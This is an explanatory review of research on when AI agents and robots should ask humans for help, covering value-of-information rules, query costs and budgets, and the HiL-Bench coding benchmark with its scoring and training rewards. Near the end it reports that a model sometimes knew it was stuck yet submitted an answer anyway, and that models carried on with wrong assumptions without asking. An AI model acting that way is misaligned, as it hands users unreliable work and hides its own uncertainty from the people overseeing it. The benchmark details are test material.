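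The value of a question also depends on timing and on other sources of information. When the agent waited until some possible answer would change its next action, the value of its question on the grid rose from 0.715 to 0.869, because by then it knew which hazard it was near. Waiting made no difference when the unknown was the squares' rewards, since knowing them helped the agent plan its route from the start. On the other problem, the question's estimated value was 0.0212. The question added only 0.0164 when the agent also unexpectedly received one random answer for free, and 0.0121 when it received two, which suggests that an agent that expects to learn something anyway should value asking about it less.

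Cohn and colleagues also describe a case in which uncertainty can lead a robot to ask for help it does not need. In an earlier method by Chernova and Veloso, a robot requests a demonstration whenever it is not confident which action to choose. If every action leads to the same next state, the robot may be unsure and ask, although any action would do. An agent that computes the expected gain from asking would not ask, because no answer could improve its plan.

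### Paying to see the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward after every action. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies an agent that receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it incurs a query cost *c*. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is the patient's outcome, and measuring it may require an expensive test. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, seen and unseen, minus its total query costs.

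The simplest version is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Two standard strategies don't help an agent decide when to look. An *optimistic* agent plays the machine with the highest payout it still considers plausible. A *Thompson sampling* agent draws one set of payouts at random from its beliefs and plays the machine that is best in that set. Both strategies choose the action that would pay most if a particular guess about the world were true. Under any such guess, playing a machine and looking pays exactly *c* less than playing it without looking, so an agent that strictly followed either strategy would never look and would never learn anything.

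The agent has to estimate the long-run value of observing. If it considers only the next observation, its estimate will usually be too low, because one more observation rarely changes which machine seems best and so has almost no value on its own.

The station question shows the same effect. An answer from a colleague who is right 90% of the time is worth nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks. Suppose there is a second, independent colleague who is equally reliable. The agent can ask the first colleague, act on the answer if it is "north", and otherwise ask the second colleague and follow that reply. It then books the right station 97.2% of the time instead of 90%, a gain of 7.2 points. It asks the second colleague 18% of the time, so at 5 points per question it loses an average of 5.9 points by asking. The plan therefore leaves it 1.3 points better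 off than not asking.

An agent that pays for each observation also loses more while learning. Telling apart two machines whose average payouts differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. An ordinary learner loses Δ each time it plays the worse machine, so it loses at most about 1/Δ on the comparison. The paying agent loses *c* on every observation, for a total of about *c*/Δ². In the worst case, the total loss over *n* rounds grows with the square root of *n* for the ordinary learner and with *n* to the power 2/3 for the paying one. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 versus 10,000.

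Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb called the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates how many looks in a row it would take to make a rival machine seem as good as the current favourite. Its estimate is 2((*T* + 1)Δ)², rounded up, where *T* is the number of times it has tried the rival and Δ is now the estimated gap. It uses the rival with the smallest estimate. It then looks only if the total cost of those looks is less than α times the loss it expects from committing to the favourite for the rest of the game, where α is adjustable.

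For example, if the agent has tried the rival 9 times and the gap is 0.1, it needs about two queries to change its choice. At a query cost of 2, that comes to about 4 in total. Suppose committing now would lose an expected 0.01 per round, and α is 1. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 10, which is more than 4, so the agent queries. With only 100 rounds left, the expected loss falls to 1, so it commits.

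In tests over 10,000 rounds, the heuristic never quite beat the best of the other methods at any given query cost, but it was more reliable across different costs. Some of the other methods did badly because they ignored the cost.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that the best strategy in this problem is to look every round up to some point and then stop for good. If the agent skips a look, it knows no more in the next round and has one fewer round to use an answer, so looking can only have become less valuable.

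### Uncertain states that are not worth a question

The difference between uncertainty and the value of information is especially clear in Krueger and colleagues' "long-Y" environment, where the agent walks along a corridor that splits into two branches at the end. At first it is equally unsure of the reward in every state. It has to pass through the whole corridor and collect the rewards there, so it gains nothing by knowing them in advance. Only the two states at the ends of the branches are worth asking about.

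To estimate the value of knowing a state's reward, the researchers compare an agent that knows it with one that does not. In their tests, the agent's initial belief about each reward was a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent learned the reward at one end exactly, it would go there when the reward was positive and to the other end when it was negative, for an average gain of 0.4 per walk. For a state in the corridor, the gain is zero. One of their formulas calculates the number of looks by multiplying the gain per walk by the number of walks left, then dividing by the query cost. With 4,096 walks and a query cost of 10, that allows about 160 looks at each end and none in the corridor.

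As expected, the methods based on value did better than the others in the long-Y. They did worse in a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, where they earned more reward but looked too often. Simulating whole strategies, such as "look at each state the first *N* times", worked better there. With a high query cost, never looking also did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues say the tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

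The value-based agents looked relatively little in early walks, when the answers would have been useful for longest. The researchers explain that the agents estimated value from one imagined environment at a time, and in many of those the answer happened not to matter. An agent built to follow the value of information can therefore still ask at the wrong times because its estimates are poor, which is important for anyone trying to recognise this motive from behaviour.

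### Asking what separates the best plans

When there are many possible policies, it is hard to compute the value of each answer. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the problem to the policies that might be best. In their example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, while a robot trying to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

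The method first finds the two candidate policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question that provides the most information about that difference. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits the state. For the two routes, the cherry's reward cancels out, so the difference is the reward for the apple minus the reward for the corn. If the robot's uncertainty about each food's reward has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. A precise answer about the apple reduces that variance to 1, while an answer about the cherry leaves it at 2.

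The method generates candidate policies by Thompson sampling, drawing possible reward functions from the agent's beliefs and finding a good policy for each. Thompson sampling cannot determine when an answer is worth requesting, but it is useful here for finding which policies could still be best.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with a program in place of the human expert. After 20 questions, a swimming robot fell short of the best achievable return by 2.4, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for methods that chose questions at random or tried to learn about rewards in general. The agent often found a better policy without a more accurate overall model of the reward, as expected if it chooses questions to improve its decision rather than to gain knowledge for its own sake. On a set of standard movement tasks, the method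 was better on average but did worse than random questions in a few.

This focus makes the method slower. The full method took about 40 hours to run on the corridor tasks, while simpler methods took two or three. Lindner and colleagues also warn that the learned rewards may not carry over well to a new environment, where the pear might be within reach. The method chooses what to ask, but it does not weigh the value of an answer against the burden of asking, so a separate rule, such as a fixed number of questions, has to determine when the agent stops.

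### Asking now or waiting for more evidence

Sometimes an agent will find out more without asking anyone. For example, a language model halfway through writing a program may soon see whether its approach works. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small model can hand a task to a larger one at any point while writing its answer. The small model keeps a running estimate *p* of the chance that its own finished answer would be right.

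The simple version of the rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. Let *c* be the cost of a handover, *w* the error cost, *q* the chance that the larger model is right, and *k* the cost of each further token, or piece of text, that the small model writes. With *n* tokens left, handing over costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*w* and finishing alone costs *nk* + (1 − *p*)*w*. The small model should therefore hand over when

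*p* < *q* − *c*/*w* + *nk*/*w*.

If the expert is always right and no tokens are left, this is Chow's threshold, 1 − *c*/*w*.

Shaikh calls this threshold myopic because it ignores the option of writing a little more before deciding. In a simulation with 40-token answers, the larger model was right 90% of the time. The penalties were 1 for a mistake, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each token. The myopic threshold fell from 83% to 75% over the course of the answer. Since the small model was right only 60% of the time overall, it handed over most tasks after a single token.

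Shaikh computed the optimal thresholds by working backwards from the last token. They were very different from the myopic ones, staying between 2% and 8% for most of the answer and jumping to 75% at the end, when no more evidence could arrive. The model with optimal thresholds handed over 40% of the tasks and got 96.0% of all answers right. The model with myopic thresholds handed over 68%, got 93.4% right and used more computation.

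So a short-sighted estimate can be wrong in either direction. The slot-machine player that considers only its next look asks too little because it ignores what several answers could do together, while the small language model asks too much because it ignores the evidence it would get by waiting. It can also be unclear why a model doesn't ask when its confidence is low. A model that is 50% sure early in its answer and carries on may be overconfident, or it may be waiting for easily obtained evidence before it decides.

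Shaikh tested a version of the idea on two real models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, using 257 short programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62% of the tasks and the large one 81%. A system that could switch to the large model partway through an answer solved about 75%, with 30% less computation than one that always let the small model finish first. The test used one constant threshold, so it does not show whether waiting for evidence helps in real models. It does show that asking for help because of doubt has a limit, since the large model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong. Doubt would have been justified on those 43 tasks, but asking the large model would not have solved them.

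### Wanting to know for other reasons

People often seek information that they cannot use. Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tried to separate usefulness from two other reasons for wanting to know. Across five studies, 543 participants each rated how much they wanted 40 pieces of information. The topics were how friends and family would rate their character, facts about finance, and facts about their health, such as whether they carried a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease.

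Participants then answered further questions about each item, from which the researchers estimated three quantities:

- *Instrumental utility* was the participant's rating of how useful the information would be.
- *Hedonic utility* was how good the participant expected to feel after finding out, minus how good they expected to feel if they never found out.
- *Cognitive utility* was how often the participant thought about the topic.

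A statistical model then estimated how strongly each quantity predicted the wish to know. The coefficients below show how much that wish, measured on a scale from −3 to +3, rose for each extra point of the predictor. The finance coefficients come from the first of two sessions, and the character coefficients come from the first study.

| Topic | Instrumental | Hedonic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
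| Character | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Finance | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

All three predicted participants' desire to know in every topic, and usefulness mattered more for finance and health than for character. Usefulness was the dominant factor for 20% of participants in the first character study and 58% in the health study. The hedonic coefficients are not directly comparable with the others because hedonic utility is a difference between two ratings and has a wider range.

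Kelly and Sharot also asked people in the character study how confident they were about what they would find out. Models that included confidence did not explain people's desire to know better than the model with the three utilities, either in this study or in the finance and health studies. This suggests being unsure was not the main reason for wanting to know, at least in these situations.

The evidence is correlational, as Kelly and Sharot point out. Participants also rated usefulness after they had said what they wanted to know, so some may have called an item useful because they had already asked for it. And rating an answer as useful doesn't show that it would change a decision. A stronger test would vary what people can do with the answer while keeping the answer the same.

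### The horizon test

The Horizon Task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, comes close to such a test. Participants choose between two slot machines. Each pays between 1 and 100 points, and one pays more on average. In the first four rounds of each game, the experimenter tells them which machine to play. In some games they play one machine three times and the other only once, so they know less about the one they played once. After the four rounds they make either one free choice or six, and they know in advance which.

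The analysis uses only the first free choice. At that point people have seen the same kind of evidence whether the horizon is one choice or six, so they should be equally uncertain about the machines. What they learn from that choice can guide five more choices if they have six, but is of no use if they have only one. If they choose the less familiar machine more often in the six-choice games, the difference must come from the longer horizon, not from greater uncertainty.

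To measure this, the researchers estimate an *information bonus*, the number of points by which the less familiar machine can lag behind and still be an even choice. Leaving aside any preference for left or right, the probability of choosing it is

1/(1 + exp(−(Δ + *A*)/(√2σ))),

where Δ is its observed average minus that of the other machine, *A* is the information bonus and σ measures how random the choices are. In the long games, people chose the less familiar machine half the time even when it was 8 points behind. The bonus was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of 30 participants. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, found the same shift.

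The short games also provide a baseline for other reasons to choose the unfamiliar machine. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing short and long games controls for a person's general liking or dislike of the unknown. Curiosity unrelated to later choices should show up in both, so only the increase from short to long games is evidence of decision value.

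Measuring the bonus separately from randomness matters because people's choices also became more random in the long games, and randomness alone can make someone pick the worse-looking machine more often. Seeking information is not enough to establish this motive either. In a version of the task for rats, the animals also made choices directed at gaining information, but the horizon had the opposite effect to the one it had in people.

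In the Horizon Task, people get information by giving up points instead of by asking an expert, but the same design works for queries. Suppose the booking agent has to arrange either one journey or six to the same place, with no feedback until all the journeys are over. The values below are for a single answer from the traveller, who is always right.

| | One journey to book | Six journeys to book |
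|---|---|---|
| Which station? (90/10, a wrong booking loses 100) | 10 | 60 |
| Which train last time? (50/50, no effect on the payoff) | 0 | 0 |

At a query cost of 15, an agent that asks for the value of the information will ask about the station when it has six journeys to book, but not when it has one. It never asks about the train, however many journeys remain. An agent that asks only because it is uncertain behaves the same way with one journey as with six, because its beliefs are the same in both cases.

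## Query cost: what asking takes, and from whom

The booking agent lost a set number of points for each question. In practice, a question can also delay the task, interrupt the expert and take effort to answer. A large burden discourages an agent from asking only if it lowers the agent's *objective*, the score it tries to maximise. Much of the burden falls on people, and the objective may leave it out.

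### Five costs and who bears them

Wang and colleagues' agents can search records for a missing requirement or ask a person. They receive separate penalties for delay, searching, interrupting the person and the person's answer. Many reinforcement learning systems instead apply a simple penalty to each query.

| Cost | Who bears it | How it can enter the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per query | The agent, in its score | A fixed deduction for each question |
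| Waiting | Whoever needs the task finished | A charge for each period the task is unfinished |
| Interruption | The expert | A charge when the agent sends the question |
| Answering | The expert | A charge when the expert replies |
| Finding the answer alone | Whoever pays for the agent's computing and tools | A charge for each search |

Unlike the other costs, the last one, the cost of searching, makes asking more attractive as it rises. Interruption and answering are separate costs because the agent may find the answer and withdraw its question after the expert has seen the notification but before the expert replies.

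Researchers often use a single penalty to represent everything the expert gives up. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), a chatbot lost between 0 and 2 points per question, a range meant to represent the teacher's patience. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the penalty to represent a person's limited time and attention. Krueger and colleagues suggest letting a person adjust the penalty to the situation, because few people can be on call all the time.

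People who ask may also worry about looking ignorant. In *High Impostors Are More Hesitant to Ask for Help*, Chen and Son (2024) gave 144 students difficult problems and a help button. Students who felt like impostors were slightly less likely to ask for help with the maths problems. The button was on a computer in a private room, so the study may understate the effect of an audience.

Counting questions misses much of the burden on the expert. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a cost of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for example because the user has already answered it. A language model rates the questions. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations, where both conversations in a pair had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher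 cost more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their judgements almost as well (74%), while reading difficulty alone did little better than chance (57%). The annotators were reading other people's conversations, so their judgements are only indirect evidence of how tiring the questions are to answer.

The researchers calculated this cost after the conversations, and it was not part of the agents' objective. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced it by 16%. A hard limit of three questions per task reduced it by 36%, and a limit of one by 73%.

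### A price or a budget

In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020), an agent can ask a teacher for help in any state, but each question carries a fixed penalty. The agent uses a rule based on the value of information to choose between asking and acting. In tests on a maze and the Atari game Freeway, agents that used the teacher earned more reward than agents that used standard reinforcement learning alone. The penalty doesn't limit the number of questions, so an agent that keeps finding questions worth the penalty will keep asking.

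Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, start from a budget for the average number of requests and look for a price that meets it. Their agent is a small language model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation and can ask a better model to take over for a step. It earns 1 for success and loses *r* for each request. Ignoring discounting, the value of its position is *S* − *rM*, where *S* is its chance of success and *M* is the number of requests it expects to make from then on. Asking is better than carrying on alone when

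*S*(ask) − *S*(alone) > *r* × (*M*(ask) − *M*(alone)).

Help is worthwhile only if the extra chance of success outweighs the penalty for the extra requests, including later ones. The researchers' algorithm also weights the two request counts by the chances of success. If help raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and saves half a request later, it adds half a request overall and is worthwhile when the penalty per request is below 0.6. If it leads to another half a request later, the penalty must be below 0.2.

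The researchers calculated how many requests to expect at each penalty per request, then adjusted the penalty so that the number fit the budget. On the harder of the two task sets, the agent succeeded 30% of the time alone and 67.5% with help at every step, which took 7.8 requests per task.

| Price | Requests per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 47.5% |
| Middle | 1.0 | 62.5% |
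| Low | 2.2 | 60.0% |

The test had only 40 tasks, so the last two rows differ by a single task. An agent that asked whenever its estimated chance of success was low did worse, succeeding 42.5% of the time with 1.0 requests per task. Each time, help improved its prospects briefly before it got into trouble again and asked for more. Asking at random moments was at least as good, with 47.5% success from 1.1 requests per task.

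### When a budget acts like a price

A budget that applies on average over many tasks can work like a constant price, as it does for Min and colleagues. Under a hard limit, the price changes as the agent works. Asking now leaves one fewer question for later, so the price is what that question would be worth if saved, which economists call a *shadow price*. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models that search for information, giving each action a shadow cost for its use of a limited budget.

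Suppose an agent has one question left and several tasks to do. For each task, the value of an answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the agent learns that value only when it reaches the task. With one task still to come, a saved question is worth 5 on average. With two to come, the agent will use the question on the first if the answer is worth more than 5. That happens half the time, for an average gain of 7.5. Otherwise it keeps a question worth 5, so a question saved with two tasks to come is worth 6.25 on average.

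| Tasks still to come | Value of saving the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.95 |

If an agent has a limited budget of questions and an answer is worth 6 now, it stays silent when two or more tasks are still to come but asks when only one is. It asks then because saving the question for later has become less valuable, though an observer might think the agent had become less sure. If it has a question for every task, the shadow price (the value of saving a question) is zero and the budget has no effect.

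Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, found the same pattern with agents that check outside facts, such as whether an order has passed inspection, instead of asking people. When agents could make most of the useful checks, judging each check by its immediate value worked well. When they could make very few, an agent trained to save some for later matched the best hand-designed schedule with 16–33% fewer checks.

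Zhang and colleagues estimated how much task reward a limit of three questions gives up for each unit of user attention it saves. Without a limit, questions after the third earned only 1.8 points of reward, on a scale of 100, per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. The limit therefore suits users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention. Limits of one to three questions kept only 49–80% of the reward that asking added. They kept 86–94% of the total reward, but agents that never asked already earned much of that total.

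The number of questions is also a poor measure of their value. On telecom support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

### Asking less and less often

A third approach sets neither a price nor a limit and requires only that the share of decisions with a query shrink towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use it for agents that can make a catastrophic mistake, meaning one that nobody can repair. The agent makes *T* decisions and can ask the expert to show it the right action before any of them. The payoff μ of a decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's *regret* is how far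 it falls short of the expert:

regret = product of the expert's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs.

Small risks compound under this objective. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, and not only the average per step, to approach zero as *T* grows.

An agent that rarely asks for help provably cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe in general. If the possible situations fall into many small regions, and the right action in one region reveals nothing about the others, the agent has to guess in most of them. In the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the expert never would.

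The positive result rests on two main assumptions:

- Under *local generalisation*, what the expert would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If *x* and *x′* are two situations, using the expert's action for *x′* in *x* changes the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between them, for some constant *L*.
- The expert follows a fixed policy from a known class, and that class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are repairable. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places.

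The agent doesn't need to see any payoffs. Over *T* decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm guarantees an expected regret of at most *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), with at most *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) queries, where *n* is how many numbers describe a situation. For a million decisions and *n* = 1, the bounds are a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries, or one for every 10 decisions. With *n* = 10, the query bound rises to 72% of decisions. The query rate eventually falls toward zero, but this can take a very long time. The expert also has to be safe, because the guarantee only makes the agent nearly as safe as the expert.

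The algorithm asks the expert for help at random moments to learn which policy the expert follows. In the example with *n* = 1, it does so with a probability of 10% at each step. It also asks when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar situation, meaning one too far from every earlier situation in which the expert took the action the agent is about to take. Neither rule accounts for the value of the expert's time, so the agent would ask just as often if that time became more valuable.

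The follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, a problem the earlier paper left open. The average regret per step and the query rate both approach zero. Regret is measured against an expert who starts in the same place, so if an agent drives into a ditch at the start, its regret includes the reward the expert would have earned on the road.

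### Searching, working or asking

Wang and colleagues give the example of a manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Each agent is missing a requirement for its purchase, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, which earlier orders may contain. In each period, the agent can search those orders or do other work on the purchase, and it can send the manager a question at any time. The manager is available in only a fraction *a* of periods and answers at most one question in each.

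Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let *p* be the initial chance that they do, and let α be the chance that a single search finds an answer that is there. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ).

The denominator is the probability of *k* failures in a row, and the numerator is the probability of *k* failures followed by a success. If *p* is 60% and α is 50%, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second, 14% for the third and 2% for the sixth.

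An agent with no other work left has two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which it asks. The other applies once it has asked, and is the number of failures after which it stops searching while it waits. A successful search at that stage saves the manager's answer, at cost η, and an expected wait of 1/*a* periods, each at cost *w*. If a search costs *c*, the agent should keep searching while

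*q*(*k*)(η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

With η and *w* equal to 1, *c* equal to 0.1 and a manager who is available half the time, the agent stops after five failures. It first asks for help immediately if interrupting the manager costs up to 1.6, after one failure if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. The agent is equally uncertain before its first search in all four cases, and only the interruption cost determines whether it asks at that point.

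An agent with other work can ask earlier than an equally uncertain agent with none, as in the first section's example from this model. The table gives the expected total costs for that example. An interruption also costs 1, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search is enough to tell whether they do. An agent that asks first can still search if the manager is away, and it withdraws its question if it finds the answer.

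| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

With these costs, the two agents have different best first moves when the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%.

The option to withdraw a question can also make an agent ask earlier. Without that option, the second agent should search first, which has a slightly higher total cost but makes the manager less likely to have to answer.

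### Several agents and one person

When several agents share the manager, each question can delay the others. Suppose the manager is always available and three agents have no other work left. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The records have a 75% chance of containing the answer for A, 10% for B and none for C.

| Unanswered questions | Total cost if A comes first | Total cost if B comes first |
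|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, the manager should first answer the question about A, the urgent task, while B's agent searches. If C is added, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. A rule that scores each question only by its own task ranks A and B the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

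Wang and colleagues' solution adds a penalty for each pair of tasks, equal to the extra cost when both tasks rely on the same person instead of one person each. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. This average was 18% lower than when the agents always asked without searching, 29% lower than when they searched once before asking, and 31% lower than when they always asked in random order.

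A stronger baseline uses agents that weigh all the costs of their own task but ignore the delay they cause for others. Compared with these agents, the method saved only 1.1% on average, but it saved 12.1% in larger simulations with 48 tasks. In a test with language models handling purchases, it saved 11.2% when the manager was rarely available and the cost of searching was high, though results varied widely across the ten cases. In that test, the self-interested agents never searched and asked four questions per case, while agents given the shared price searched 3.6 times and asked three questions. Both had the same information, but only the shared-price agents' objective included the cost to other tasks.

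In the model, answers are always correct and agents never act on a guess. An agent that could guess and fix its mistakes later would have another alternative to asking.

### A price that depends on the person

A fixed fee also ignores how people react to being asked. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, had 140 people play office workers in an online game while a lost robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They did so for 29% of the 1,260 requests. The researchers' model gives the probability of help as

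1/(1 + exp(−*f*)), where *f* = *h* − 0.05 − 5.90*b* − 8.60*b*ρ.

Here *h* is how helpful the person is compared with the average, and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked. Busyness, *b*, is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next task, divided by the time they have. The formula gives these probabilities for a person of average helpfulness:

| | Robot asked in one of the last five encounters | Robot asked in all five |
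|---|---|---|
| Free time (*b* = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Medium (*b* = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| High (*b* = 1/3) | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests put people off only when they were busy. People also differed greatly in how helpful they were. Someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 58% of the time in the medium row, even if the robot asked at every encounter.

The more often people refuse, the more the robot loses before it gets help. If it loses 0.2 for each request, it loses about 0.4 on average per successful request when the person has free time. That rises to about 1.9 when the person is moderately busy and the robot has asked every time. Reaching the right room earns only 1, so asking isn't worthwhile in that case. If the person is busy, each request also makes later ones less likely to succeed.

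In a second study with 100 people, a robot that used the full model asked for help 7.8 times in 20 encounters. A robot that ignored individual differences asked 9.6 times, and one that ignored the person's situation asked 10.4 times. The first robot still received help slightly more often, 3.8 times compared with 3.3 and 3.5. These results come from an online game, so the numbers may differ in a real office.

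Changing the penalty for asking is a better test of whether query cost is the motive than changing how busy the person is, because a busy person is also less likely to provide an answer. When Nanavati and colleagues tried different penalties with simulated people, the robots always asked at a penalty of 0, asked in 25–50% of encounters at 0.2, and never asked at 1. Query cost is a motive when an agent asks less as the penalty rises, even though it is no more confident and the answer would be just as useful.

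## Trained habits and asking to be spared the work

An agent asks less when questions are penalized and more when they are rewarded. Suppose it earns a bonus *b* for every question, whatever the answer. In Chow's rule the query cost *c* becomes *c* − *b*, so the asking threshold rises from 1 − *c*/*w* to 1 − (*c* − *b*)/*w*. With a query cost of 4 and an error cost *w* of 20, the threshold is 80% without a bonus. A bonus of 3 raises it to 95%, and a bonus of 5 raises it above 100%, so the agent asks even when it is certain.

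Agents usually earn such bonuses only during training. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it tended to come before high rewards, so the agent may keep asking out of habit after the rewards end.

### Tasks with missing details

The most detailed evidence on rewarding agents for asking questions comes from *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the data company Scale AI. It tests whether coding agents ask for help when they can't complete a task without it. The benchmark has 150 software engineering tasks and 150 tasks that involve turning a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Annotators removed, made vague or contradicted three to five details in each task. For example, a task might ask for "overcrowded" schools when nothing in the database defines overcrowding. Of the 1,131 resulting problems, 42% are missing information,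 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are conflicting requirements. Many become apparent only once the agent has started work.

The agent can ask about a gap with a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model instead of a human to compare the question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing detail. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Scale Labs' public results page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describes two checks on the tasks. Without the tool, agents must solve fewer than 5% of the tasks, which shows that they cannot guess the details. With all the details provided, at least one model must solve 85%, which shows that the gaps are the main obstacle.

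The benchmark scores questions with a measure named Ask-F1. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. Recall, *R*, is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean,

Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which target different gaps, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and Ask-F1 is 67%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. If it covered all four gaps with 50 questions, its Ask-F1 would be only 15%.

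The technical paper, *HiL Bench*, compares four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| | Solved with full information | Solved with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
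| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop in solved tasks is larger than the failure to ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If a task had four gaps and the agent had a 61% chance of asking about each one, independently of the others, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts.

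The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked few questions, about half of them relevant, and otherwise carried on with wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more on the SQL tasks, but its questions were often too broad. Claude found the most gaps on the SQL tasks but asked many irrelevant questions on the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues also report that Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On the SQL tasks, this happened in nine of 20 of what they class as alignment failures when Claude had no tool for asking, and in eight of 20 when it had one.

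Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Scale Labs ranked Meta's Muse Wonder first with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. The ranking page doesn't specify the measure used, and some older models score higher there than in the paper, so these scores can safely be compared only with each other. They show that failing to ask was not a lasting limit of language models, but they don't show why the newer ones ask.

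### Rewarding relevant questions

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They did so separately for each domain, with 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing. Each question earned

- +0.3 if it targeted a gap
- −0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated a question about a gap the agent had already resolved.

At the end of a task, the agent also earned the share of the gaps it had asked about, from 0 to 1.

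If only the immediate reward counts, a question with a chance *q* of being relevant earns 0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive when *q* is above 25%. The final reward lowers this threshold. In a task with four gaps, each newly found gap adds 0.25 at the end, so a relevant question earns 0.55 in total, and asking raises the expected reward when *q* is above about 15%.

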